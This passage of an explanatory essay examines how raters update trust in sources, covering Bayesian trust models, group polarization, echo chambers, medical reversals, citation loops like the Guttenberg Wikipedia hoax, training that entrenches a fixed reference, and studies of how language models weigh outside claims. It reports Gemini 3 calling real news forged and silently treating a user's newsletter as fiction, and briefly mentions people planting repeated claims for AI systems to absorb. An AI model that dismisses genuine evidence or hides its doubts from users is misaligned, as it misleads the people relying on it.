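Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare expectation-based updating, which relies on the rater's existing beliefs, with outcome-based updating, which relies on how often a source's claims turned out true. The outcome-based method works only if the rater can treat outcomes as certain. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that this invites a regress. Nobody observes a pregnancy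 directly, only a growing belly or a newborn baby, and we need some reason to trust those observations too. They still think the distinction is useful, because a birth settles the question by any ordinary standard. The more practical difficulty is that raters often have to judge a source before any outcome is known, or when none ever will be. They then have only their expectations to go on, which an agreement score takes from the reference corpus.

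### Sources that are either right or guessing

Bovens and Hartmann's (2003) simple model of expectation-based updating assumes that a reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one says yes with a fixed probability *a* whether or not the claim is true. Let *t* be the rater's trust, the probability that the source is reliable, and let *h* be the probability that the rater gives the claim before hearing the report.

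Suppose that *t* and *a* are both 0.5 and *h* is 0.1. Out of 1,000 such cases:

- In 500, the source is reliable. The claim is true in 50 of these, and the source says yes in exactly those 50.
- In the other 500, the source guesses. It says yes in 250 of these, and the claim is true in 25 of the 250.

The sources say yes 300 times in all. The claim is true in 75 of those cases, so a yes raises belief in the claim from 0.1 to 0.25. The source is reliable in only 50 of them, so trust falls from 0.5 to 0.17. The general formulas are:

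new belief = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (ht + (1 − t)a)

new trust = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

Each yes therefore multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h/a, where h is the probability of the claim before the answer and a is the probability that a guesser says yes. Trust in the source rises if h is greater than a and falls if h is smaller.

Now suppose that the 0.1 comes from a fixed reference corpus that makes three true claims on separate subjects look improbable. A source correctly reports all three. Its reports can't change the corpus, so each claim starts at 0.1:

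| Report | Belief in the claim afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| First | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.008 |

The source has made no mistakes, but the rater now gives it less than a 1% chance of being reliable, and its third report hardly affects the rater's belief. An outcome-based rater who saw later trials confirm the three claims would double the odds that the source is reliable after each confirmation, raising trust from 0.5 to 0.89.

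Under expectation-based updating, the source could regain a trust of 0.5 by making nine claims that each have a probability of 90% in the corpus, and it could copy all nine from there. But if even one of the true claims had a probability of zero in the corpus, reporting it would have reduced trust to zero, and no later report could have raised it.

### Sources that may be systematically wrong

Real sources are rarely perfect or completely random, and some are wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a model that allows for this. A source's reliability can be any number from 0, for a source that is always wrong, through 0.5, for a guesser, to 1. The rater assigns a probability to each possible reliability, and *t* now stands for the average. When the source says yes, the new belief is:

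th / (th + (1 − t)(1 − h))

The rater also revises the probability of each possible reliability *x*, multiplying it by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), which is the chance that a source of that reliability would say yes. (The rater then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.)

Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, summarizes the effects in a table like this one, where a source is trusted if *t* is above 0.5 and distrusted if it is below:

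| Source | Report | Existing belief | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Fits the belief | Strengthens | Rises |
| Trusted | Contradicts it | Weakens | Falls |
| Distrusted | Fits the belief | Weakens | Rises |
| Distrusted | Contradicts it | Strengthens | Falls |

The last row describes someone who thinks a source is usually wrong and therefore takes its disagreement as confirmation.

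In this model, the three true but surprising reports do more damage. Suppose average trust starts at 2/3, with higher reliabilities more probable than lower ones. The first report lowers trust to 0.55 and the second to 0.45. The rater now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so the third report lowers belief in its claim from 0.10 to 0.08.

### Why the order of reports matters

Suppose a source answers the same yes-or-no question six times, saying yes three times and no three times. A rater who starts at 50% and never revises trust returns to 50%, whatever the order of the answers. If the rater instead revises both belief and trust with Olsson's formulas after each report, again with an initial trust of 2/3, three yeses followed by three noes leave the belief at 56%. The reverse order leaves it at 44%. The early reports shift the belief, so the later ones look surprising and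 count for less.

This order effect is a mistake. After the first yes, the two estimates are no longer independent, because if the claim is true, the source is more likely to be reliable. A rater who updates one report at a time keeps the new belief and trust but forgets this link. Considering all six reports together preserves the link and gives 50% in either order.

However, Merdes and colleagues argue that the exact calculation also has a problem. It gives the same answer as hearing all the reports at once, so the final belief depends on the rater's initial trust in the source, and what the rater learns about the source along the way makes no difference. They also doubt that real people could calculate this way, since they would have to remember every report and redo the calculation with each new one. Their argument concerns repeated reports on one question. A website usually makes claims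 on many questions, and then trust learned from one claim does affect belief in the next, even in the exact calculation, as in the table of three surprising reports.

### Does revising trust make beliefs more accurate?

Merdes and colleagues tested one-at-a-time versions of both models in a simulation. In each run, a simulated rater, or *agent*, received ten reports from one source about a single claim. They tried 21 values for the source's true reliability, from 0 to 1, and 21 for the base rate (how often the claim was true), and ran each combination 1,000 times. The agents started with a trust of 2/3 and a belief of 50%. For comparison, one agent kept its trust at about 2/3 throughout, and another knew the source's true reliability. They measured error as the squared difference between the final belief and the truth.

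The agents that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that never did. Von Sydow and colleagues note that when sources were quite reliable, agents using Olsson's model did slightly worse than those with fixed trust. They call these earlier results "disastrous".

None of the agents coped with sources that were usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but an agent that starts with some trust cannot discover that the source is lying. Three identical false reports raise belief in the false claim from 50% to 90%, and trust from 0.67 to 0.75, because each report fits the belief that the previous ones created. Starting with less trust doesn't help, because an agent with an average trust of 0.5 and a belief of 50% learns nothing from the source.

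In a further test, the agents started with the true base rate as their belief, so if claims of a given type were true 95% of the time, they began 95% confident in such a claim. This helped Olsson's agents estimate the source's reliability, especially when the base rate was close to 0 or 1. When sources were usually wrong, these agents also became more accurate than the other trust-revising agents and the fixed-trust agents, although their errors often remained large. But with very reliable sources and extreme base rates, they did worse than both, and even worse than Olsson agents without the base rate. At these extremes, the trust-revising agents relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports.

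Olsson's formulas show how this can happen. Suppose that only 5% of claims of some type are true, and that a source which is always right keeps asserting one of the true ones. The first report raises the agent's belief from 5% to 9.5%, and the second raises it to 10.4%. By then average trust has fallen to 0.43, so the third report lowers the belief to 8.1%. If the agent had kept its trust at its initial 2/3, each report would have doubled the odds, and ten reports would have raised the belief to 98%.

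The agent in this example goes wrong even though the base rate is correct. A reference corpus can mislead an agent in the same way if it is accurate about most claims of some type but the source is reporting an exception.

Results are somewhat better when agents communicate. von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents who gathered evidence and also told one another what they believed once they were fairly sure. At first, the agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster than those whose trust stayed fixed. But the fixed-trust agents caught up, and when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, they overtook the others. Some of the trust-revising groups had split into two camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

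### Why groups polarize

This splitting is called *polarization*. Olsson describes his 2013 simulations of it, in which agents gathered no evidence and only told one another what they believed. In one set of 1,000 groups, the agents mostly trusted each other and leaned slightly towards a claim. Within ten rounds, nearly all of them were certain of it. Groups polarized when trust didn't match reliability, because agents either trusted others who gave false reports or distrusted others who told the truth.

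Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested Olsson's model much more widely. Each group had 50 agents, who communicated and also investigated the claim themselves, getting the right result about 60% of the time on average. They simulated 285 kinds of group, combining five patterns of starting belief, three ways of varying trust and 19 levels of trust. They ran each simulation for 30 rounds and averaged the results over 20,000 repetitions. All 285 kinds of group polarized to some degree, and most polarized as much as possible.

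Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause of the polarization. Switching off trust revision slowed it but did not stop it. Preventing agents from repeating themselves without new evidence did not stop it either. Agents who reach complete certainty can never change their minds in this model, but that only makes an existing split permanent. The researchers concluded that the agents lack a proper response to *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well they have reasoned or investigated. When others disagree, an agent trusts them less but does not become less confident in its own investigations.

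Olsson replies that this can't be the root cause, because the groups in the 2013 study polarized without investigating anything. Lowering their trust in their own investigations would have changed nothing. Olsson instead blames expectation-based updating combined with the possibility that a source is systematically wrong. In Olsson's example, Mary and John hear the same source repeat a true claim. Mary starts out 75% sure of it and John 25%. Both have an average trust of 0.5 in the source, so the first report leaves their beliefs unchanged. But it fits Mary's belief, so she begins to trust the source, while John begins to distrust it. From the second report onwards, their beliefs move apart.

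If John starts with a trust of 0.46 and Mary with 0.54, their beliefs diverge after the first report, to 22% and 78%. Their trust differs from the start, so their beliefs would move apart even if trust never changed. This helps explain why switching off trust revision did not prevent polarization. Revising trust can create and deepen distrust, but a group that already contains enough distrust can split even if no one revises their trust.

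Olsson also argues that polarization can be rational, partly because the average belief in the truth may rise as a group splits. If John starts out 10% confident in a true claim and Mary 75%, their average is 42.5%. It rises to 50% when John becomes certain that the claim is false and Mary that it is true. But if they start at 25% and 90%, the average falls from 57.5% to 50%. Even when it rises, the average doesn't show that John has become certain of something false.

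### Polarization without liars

Groups can also polarize when nobody suspects anyone of being systematically wrong. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models scientists who share real test results instead of opinions. The scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is better. Those who think the new treatment is better test it and send their results to everyone. The others stick to the familiar treatment and learn about the new one only from their colleagues.

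Each scientist discounts a colleague's results according to the difference *d* between their beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that the scientist would have given to a result before hearing of it, and let *m* measure how quickly mistrust grows. After a colleague reports the result, the scientist's probability that it really occurred is:

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

If the two hold the same belief, *d* is 0 and the scientist accepts the result completely. If *m* is 2 and their beliefs differ by 50 percentage points or more, the formula gives *p*, so the report has no effect.

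In one of their examples, two scientists start out 60% and 30% confident in the new treatment. The more confident one tests it, gets a good result and rises to 88%. The other discounts the result and rises only to 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 points, so the sceptic will discount the next result even more.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of the simulations ended in polarization, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. These shares depend on the settings, but the effect of mistrust is more general. When the level of mistrust, *m*, was 1 or less, the scientists always reached agreement eventually, though at 1 it took two to three times as long as with no mistrust. At higher values, sceptics' beliefs could end up so far from their colleagues' that they ignored those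 colleagues for good. Greater mistrust also left more scientists with the false belief.

This result narrows Olsson's explanation. A scientist in this model can ignore a colleague without treating the colleague's results as evidence for the opposite conclusion. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which scientists do treat distant colleagues' results that way, but polarization doesn't require it, because ignoring a source completely is enough to make a split permanent.

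Two people's beliefs can diverge even when those beliefs have no influence on their trust in sources. Suppose one website says that a drug is safe and another says that it is not. Alice gives the first website a 60% chance of being reliable and the second 20%, while Bob does the opposite. If Alice starts out 60% sure that the drug is safe and Bob 40%, then in Bovens and Hartmann's model, with *a* at 0.5, the two reports move Alice to 80% and Bob to 20%.

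Neither person has dismissed a website for disagreeing, so both respect the principle of Independence from the previous section. Their beliefs diverge because they initially trusted different websites. This couldn't happen in Bovens and Hartmann's model with only one website and one report, because a report that a claim is true never lowers belief in it. Divergence after reading the same mixed evidence therefore doesn't show that either person judged the evidence by whether it suited them.

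### How people revise their trust

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise belief and trust together. Participants read short texts in which, for example, a specialist nurse or a drug addict recommended a remedy for a severe cough. The remedy was either the expected one, plenty to drink, or an unexpected one, valium. Some participants rated how convincing the claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. Others rated the source's reliability before and after reading the claim. (*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares a language model's ratings before and after a message in a similar way.)

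Collins and colleagues ran the experiments first with 230 people, recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, and then with 158 online workers. The average changes were:

| Rating | Condition | First group | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | Reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim | Unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Reliability of the source | Expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
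| Reliability of the source | Unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

People used a claim's plausibility to judge its source. The evidence is stronger for gains in trust, which appeared in both groups, than for losses, because the drop of 0.20 among the online workers was too uncertain to show whether trust really fell. The unexpected claims were false, but participants did not know this and were reacting to how unlikely the claims seemed. They had rated them at about 3 and 4 out of 10 on average before learning who made them.

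Belief in a claim also fell when an unreliable source made it. Bovens and Hartmann's model can't explain this, because in that model the worst possible source is a guesser, whose report has no effect. Olsson's model can, if people think that some sources are usually wrong. Alternatively, people may hear a drug addict recommend a remedy and wonder why no doctor has. Merdes and colleagues mention this kind of inference, an argument from ignorance, as a possible factor in similar findings.

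In a final experiment with 416 people, Collins and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to a new subject, without asking about reliability. Participants read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim from the same source. For example, a nurse who had recommended valium for a cough might then say that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. Participants found the second claim less convincing after an unexpected first claim than after an expected one, by 0.64 points out of 10. Comparisons with a group that saw only the second claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear how much of this difference came from lost trust and how much from gained trust.

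## Can a fixed reference shut out correction?

Sources that correct an error in the reference corpus lose points for contradicting the corpus. If a system then hides or discredits those sources, the people who could correct the reference may never learn of its errors.

Some writers call this kind of isolation *epistemic closure*, a phrase with two unrelated meanings. In the theory of knowledge, closure is the principle that someone who knows a fact, and knows that a second fact follows from it, can also know the second. The dogmatism paradox uses this principle to get from "my car is parked outside" to "any evidence that it isn't there is misleading". A fixed reference can cause closure in the sense used in political commentary, where a community takes its information only from its own members and the outlets they approve of.

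### Unheard voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen describes two ways a community can close itself off. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear outside voices. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from professors of aesthetics who care mostly about opera, ballet and contemporary art. The professors may all be intelligent and reliable, but this person could miss new developments in rap, or even the country's slide into fascism. Because nobody has taught this person to distrust other sources, reading a good newspaper would solve the problem.

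In an *echo chamber*, members do hear outside voices but distrust them. Nguyen's definition has three parts:

- Members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders.
- People have to accept certain core beliefs to count as members.
- Those core beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders.

Contrary evidence can strengthen an echo chamber. Members of one internet forum believed that a pizza restaurant was hiding a child-trafficking ring. One of them entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no children and surrendered to the police. The others decided he was a paid actor and took this as further confirmation of the conspiracy.

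Not everyone agrees that bubbles are so easy to burst. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* quotes a 2021 paper by Anderson, who thinks that people in bubbles also tend to "resist correction" of false claims.

Nguyen doesn't object to distrust itself, since nobody can check every expert. If a group supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation, Nguyen thinks that is enough reason to disregard the group on all social and moral topics. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would also have been right to distrust most people. The same pattern of trust can therefore protect either true or false beliefs.

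### Warning people about dissent

Echo chambers often warn their members about what outsiders will say. Begby (2021) calls this *evidential preemption*. A speaker makes a claim and adds that others will present evidence against it, implying that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already considered it. In 2015, for example, the commentator Bill O'Reilly told his audience that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited. O'Reilly then gave his own explanation, which was new technology and the cost of doing business.

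Begby argues that when a speaker warns us that we will encounter contrary evidence, it can be rational to discount that evidence. If we trust the speaker's claim, we should also trust the speaker's assessment of the evidence for it. The contrary evidence also has less effect because we were expecting it. Nguyen adds that listeners may come to trust the speaker more because the prediction came true. Begby doesn't consider every such warning manipulative, since it can also help people who lack the time or knowledge to work through complicated evidence.

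Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning itself gives us no reason to discount opposing views. If a stranger tells us it is 2 PM but warns that others may say 4 PM, we should become less confident that it is 2 PM. A law professor's warning about other people's views of a court ruling might persuade us, but only because we already trust the professor more than those people. We could discount their views for the same reason without any warning.

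A numerical example shows what Butzer means. Suppose we have no opinion on a yes-or-no question. Smith, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, and Jones, who is right 70% of the time, independently of Smith, says no. After hearing both, we should be 79% sure that the answer is yes. If Smith also tells us that Jones will say no, and we believe this, we should go straight to 79% and stay there when Jones speaks, so the warning affects only when we take Jones's opinion into account.

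Thomas Kelly objects to preemption with a case in which two equally expert speakers each warn us against the other, and a coin toss decides whom we hear first. It would be irrational to let the coin decide what we believe. Begby accepts this but says preemption works if we have good reason to trust the first speaker and know nothing about the second. Butzer answers that we should still lower our confidence as soon as we hear that an apparently sincere person disagrees.

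The same reasoning applies to a label warning readers that a website's critics are unreliable, or that pages disputing a medical library spread misinformation. If Butzer is right, readers should discount those pages only as far as they have evidence that the library is more accurate.

### What a filter does to dissenting pages

A filter produces a bubble if it drops low-scoring pages before a person or a language model reads them. It can drop the most useful pages first. For example, a website that makes ten checkable claims, each correctly identifying an error in the reference, gets an agreement score of zero.

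The filter comes closer to an echo chamber if it also uses the score to judge a source's other claims. Even if the website's ten corrections all concerned painkillers, the program would then rank its pages about vaccines last too. Agreement with the reference would be a condition for being trusted, which meets the first two parts of Nguyen's definition.

The third part requires a reason to distrust outsiders. A reference could contain one, for example in a list of discredited websites. Its builders could also supply one through the circular reasoning described earlier, by treating low scores as evidence that the reference is right.

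A program avoids both problems if it rates claims separately, shows readers the strongest contradicting pages and passes those pages on to the people who maintain the reference. The maintainers also need grounds for adding new material other than its agreement with the reference. If they added only medical trials that matched the library's existing articles, a mistaken article could keep out the trial that exposed it.

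### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Facebook enforced a reference on a very large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a company post that Facebook updated as its rules changed, records one rule that lasted 107 days. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health organizations, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It also warned that it might delete accounts, pages and groups that repeatedly shared such claims, which would have silenced them on every other subject. On 26 May it stopped removing the claim, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the disease and advice from public health experts.

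The reversal didn't mean the claim was true. In a report published by WHO (2025), 27 experts concluded that the available evidence favours spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO has not ruled out a laboratory leak, partly because China has not shared requested information about early cases, market animals and laboratories in Wuhan. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), by contrast, presents a leak as the true origin in its title. Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reported that the release of Anthony Fauci's pandemic diaries had revived the debate that July.

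A laboratory leak and a man-made virus are also different claims, because a laboratory can leak a virus collected from nature. Facebook's rule covered only the claim that the virus was man-made, but it treated a question about the disease's origin as closed while investigators were still working on it. An agreement score would have the same problem today. A page saying that the virus probably came from animals, but that this is unproven, fits WHO's position and contradicts the White House's.

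Facebook attributed its change of policy to investigations and expert advice. Posts it had already removed could no longer alert other users to a mistake. In its announcement, the company didn't mention restoring those posts or any accounts it had deleted under the rule.

Facebook usually attached warning labels to false claims instead of removing them, but labels can also keep people from seeing a page. According to Rosen, 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not view the original content. Software also looked for copies of stories that fact-checkers had rated false. In March 2020, about 4,000 fact-checking articles led to labels on about 40 million posts, an average of about 10,000 posts per article. Such a system can spread a mistaken rating as efficiently as a correct one.

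### How often medicine reverses itself

The Facebook case is a single example, so it can't show how often references are wrong. Medicine provides better data, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. They call the result a *medical reversal* if the treatment proves no better than an older or less intensive one.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched two leading journals from 2003 to 2017 and a third from 2011 to 2017. They found 1,644 randomized trials of established practices and counted 396 (24%) as reversals. They also checked for systematic reviews, which assess all the relevant studies on a question, and excluded another 19 candidates that these reviews had refuted. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The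 other 78 had not been reviewed.

National guidelines used to recommend long compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of 2,527 patients published in 2009, 10% of those assigned stockings developed clots in deep veins, compared with 10.5% of the others, and 5% had adverse effects, compared with 1%. Before that trial, a website that advised stroke patients against the stockings would have lost points for contradicting a reference based on the guidelines.

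Rates of reversal for established medical practices vary. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of one general medical journal from 2001 to 2010, which found evidence for reversal in 40% of the articles that re-examined an established practice. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in leading cancer journals, or 13%.

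These rates don't mean that between 13% and 40% of medical knowledge is wrong. Researchers may be more likely to test practices they already doubt, and editors may prefer to publish surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established even if it was not widespread. But mistakes can survive because nobody looks for them. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a study by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices. They found attempts to repeat the original research for only 66, and the results were inconsistent with the original study for 56% of those.

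Corrections can also take a long time to reach official advice. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* examined 19 single-hospital trials in which a treatment reduced deaths among critically ill adults. Later trials at several hospitals rarely confirmed the benefit. But recommendations based on the early trials had entered international guidelines, where they typically stayed unchanged for a decade. During that time, a website that reported the later evidence could have scored worse than one that repeated the guidelines.

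Some trials should never have entered the reference. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites Alfirevic and colleagues, who used a screening tool for trustworthiness to check 374 trials in 18 Cochrane systematic reviews. They concluded that 95 of the trials (25%) should be excluded. Excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews.

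### Most dissent may be wrong and still be useful

A defender of fixed references could accept all this and reply that most people who contradict a good reference are mistaken. Facebook's list of false claims supports this. Besides the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, it included claims that vaccines don't work, that they cause autism and that catching the disease is safer than getting vaccinated. In its May 2021 announcement, the company withdrew only the rule about the virus's origin.

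The strength of this reply depends on how often the reference is wrong and how well its critics identify the wrong entries. In an invented example, a reference has 1,000 entries, of which 990 are right. Websites dispute 50 of the correct entries and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. The websites are mistaken about 50 of the 56 entries they dispute, or 89%, so a reader who knows nothing else should side with the reference.

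But an editor should still check disputed entries, because each has an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for a randomly chosen entry. A search engine can therefore have good reason to rank a dissenting page low even when the reference's editors have good reason to read it.

If the reference is less accurate, readers should take dissent more seriously too. Suppose 24% of its entries are wrong, the same as the share of reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found. If websites dispute correct and wrong entries at the same rates as before, the websites are right in 79% of disputes. A whole medical library is unlikely to be that inaccurate, but its entries on doubtful treatments might be.

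Both calculations assume that websites dispute wrong entries much more often than correct ones. If websites disputed entries at random, their objections would not help locate the errors. The calculations also count disputed entries rather than pages. A false rumour may appear on thousands of pages and a correction on only one, so counting pages could make almost all dissent look worthless.

### A false name that became its own source

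Sometimes a reference stays wrong because other sources have copied its error. One well-documented case began on 8 February 2009, when an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to the ten given names in Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg's Wikipedia article, the evening before his official nomination as Germany's economy minister.

The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* describes how quickly the name spread. On Monday the newspaper Bild printed it on its front page and asked in the headline whether readers had to remember it. Spiegel Online, Germany's leading news site, published it too. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* also names the newspapers taz and Süddeutsche Zeitung and the television news site heute.de among the outlets that copied it.

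Someone then noticed the extra name on Wikipedia and removed it. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) reports that the name was soon back in the article, with one of the press stories cited as the source. That story had relied on Wikipedia for the name.

The prankster confessed on Tuesday in a guest article for BILDblog, a website that criticizes the media. Bild and Spiegel Online published corrections. Spiegel Online admitted that its writer had checked the name only on Wikipedia, despite having received an accurate report from the news agency DPA.

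Wikipedia and several major news outlets briefly gave the same false name, which came from one person's edit. A program that used Wikipedia as its reference would have rewarded the newspapers for printing the name and penalized DPA for leaving it out. Using those newspapers as the reference would have given the same result.

Checking the dates could have helped, because the cited story appeared after the name was added to Wikipedia and might have copied it from there. A report published before the edit could not have done so. Later reports can still be independent, but an editor has to find out where their writers got the information.

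### Writing and training for the reference

This kind of loop can also develop without a prank. If a website's traffic depends on its agreement score, correcting the reference loses the owner traffic that repeating it would gain. In the earlier example, a website raised its score from 0.544 to 0.772 by copying half its claims from the reference. As more owners copy the reference, websites agree with it more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that the reference is right.

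People can also plant claims for AI systems to find. They might publish the same statement on many pages, or place it in minor outlets hoping that more respected ones will repeat it. This is most likely to work if a system counts every repetition as separate confirmation or builds its reference corpus from text that anyone can influence.

Encyclopedias written by AI give errors another way to spread. The best known is Grokipedia, launched in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI and written by its language model, Grok. If a chatbot cites a Grokipedia article, the citation may look like independent support, but the chatbot and Grok may have learned the same mistake from the same training text. The audit of nine language models described earlier suggests that models do share some errors. Websites could then repeat the chatbot's answer, and Grokipedia could later cite those websites.

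Developers can also build such a loop into training. In one simple method, a model writes many answers, a checking program selects some, and the developers train the model on those. If the program compares answers with a fixed reference, the model learns to produce what the reference already supports.

Take a yes-or-no question that the model initially answers correctly 70% of the time. Suppose the program accepts 90% of the answers that match the reference and 10% of those that don't, and that after each round the model gives the two answers in the same proportions as in the accepted set. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

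| Rounds of training | Correct answers if the reference is right | Correct answers if the reference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 95% | 21% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 3% |

Each round multiplies the odds that the model gives the reference's answer by nine, whether or not that answer is true. After two rounds with a wrong reference, the model almost never gives the correct answer, even though it originally did most of the time.

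Training of this kind can also reduce variety among correct answers. Suppose a model gives two correct explanations equally often, but the program accepts the first 90% of the time and the second only 60% of the time because the first sounds more like the reference. After one round of training, the model gives the first explanation 60% of the time. This rises to 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. The answers are still correct, but a reader who would have understood the second explanation better will rarely see it.

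Developers can slow these changes by penalizing large departures from the original model or by mixing unselected answers into the training data. But both methods work the same way whether the reference is right or wrong, so they also slow the improvement from training against a correct one.

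## Do language models use their training as the reference?

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Google's language model Gemini 3 and couldn't convince it that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles, pictures and Wikipedia entries. Gemini called them all fake, pointed out details that supposedly gave them away, and accused him of making them with generative AI. Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once Gemini could search the web itself, it accepted the date. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account, in which he also says the model's built-in instructions may have been out of date.

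Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff. Gemini used what it had learned in training as a hidden reference corpus here, comparing each article with it and rejecting those that didn't fit.

Other users saw similar reasoning even when Gemini had been told the date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit an issue. Blair reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that the model's instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but its reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". Gemini then returned the edits without mentioning any doubt.

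In February 2026, Jeff Kaufman found that Gemini 3 still reasoned this way with search on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes it describing real search results about the US vice president as "almost certainly simulated". When asked who leads the Department of War, it treated the question as possible satire or an alternate reality but correctly named Pete Hegseth. Kaufman writes that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer but wasted time treating the present as hypothetical.

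These anecdotes come from a few users and don't show how often the problem occurred, but they illustrate why more evidence may not help. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to it being 2024 with nobody showing it articles from 2025, 9% to it being 2024 with someone testing it with forged ones, and 1% to it being 2025. The first article rules out the first possibility, which leaves a 90% chance that the article is forged and a 10% chance that it is real. Another hundred articles don't change those odds if a forger would have produced them too. A search the model runs itself can settle the question, unless the model treats the results as possibly part of the test.

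The training cutoff doesn't fully explain why Gemini called real events counterfactual. One of them was Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, which happened before its training data ended. A plausible explanation is that most of its training text was older, and text set in 2025 was usually a forecast or fiction.

Models also make the opposite mistake. In the test described earlier, Qwen and Llama models usually abandoned correct answers after reading a document with a wrong one. Controlled experiments give a better idea of when a model follows its training rather than the text.

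### When a claim conflicts with what the model knows

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. Then they told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so about four in five claims were false.

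*Truth discernment* measures whether models change their answers more when a claim would improve them. If the true answer is 40 and the model first says 60, adopting a claim of 40 would reduce its error by 20, while adopting a claim of 80 would increase it by 20. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between this reduction in error and the size of the model's change. It is 1 if more helpful claims always cause larger changes, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

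The scores ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Over all trials, the models responded as follows:

| First answer | Response to the claim | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept the answer | 28.3% |
| Right | Changed it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Kept the answer | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |

The models used their training as a reference to some extent. When a model's first answer was right and the claim was false, it kept its answer 71% of the time on average, ranging from 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 92% for GPT-5. When its first answer was wrong, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. The researchers chose how many claims would be false, and most claims on reputable sites are true, so this doesn't mean that web search makes answers worse.

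Outside information helped most on the kinds of question that a model already answered well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of the first answers correlated at 0.58 with how often the model's changes were good rather than bad. A model needs some idea of the right figure to recognize that another is far off. Developers add web search to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but in those gaps the model has little to check a claim against. The gaps are also uneven, with first answers 93% more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries.

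A model that knows little about a topic could still rely on the source's reputation. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with 132 news sites that differed in popularity and reliability. They measured reliability with a score that combines several sets of expert ratings. How much a model changed its answer correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the more reliable one caused the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time.

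The models were given the claims by a user who might have misquoted the site, so the researchers repeated the test on two models, either telling them that a web search had verified the quotation or showing them the quotation as a search result. The results were similar.

Larger and newer models were better at telling true from false but no better at favouring reliable sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model notice an implausible figure, whereas judging a news site takes knowledge of that site.

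### Do models know which news sites are reliable?

Models have some information about news sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site before answering again, the models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.41, close to the 0.50 in the audit of nine models described earlier.

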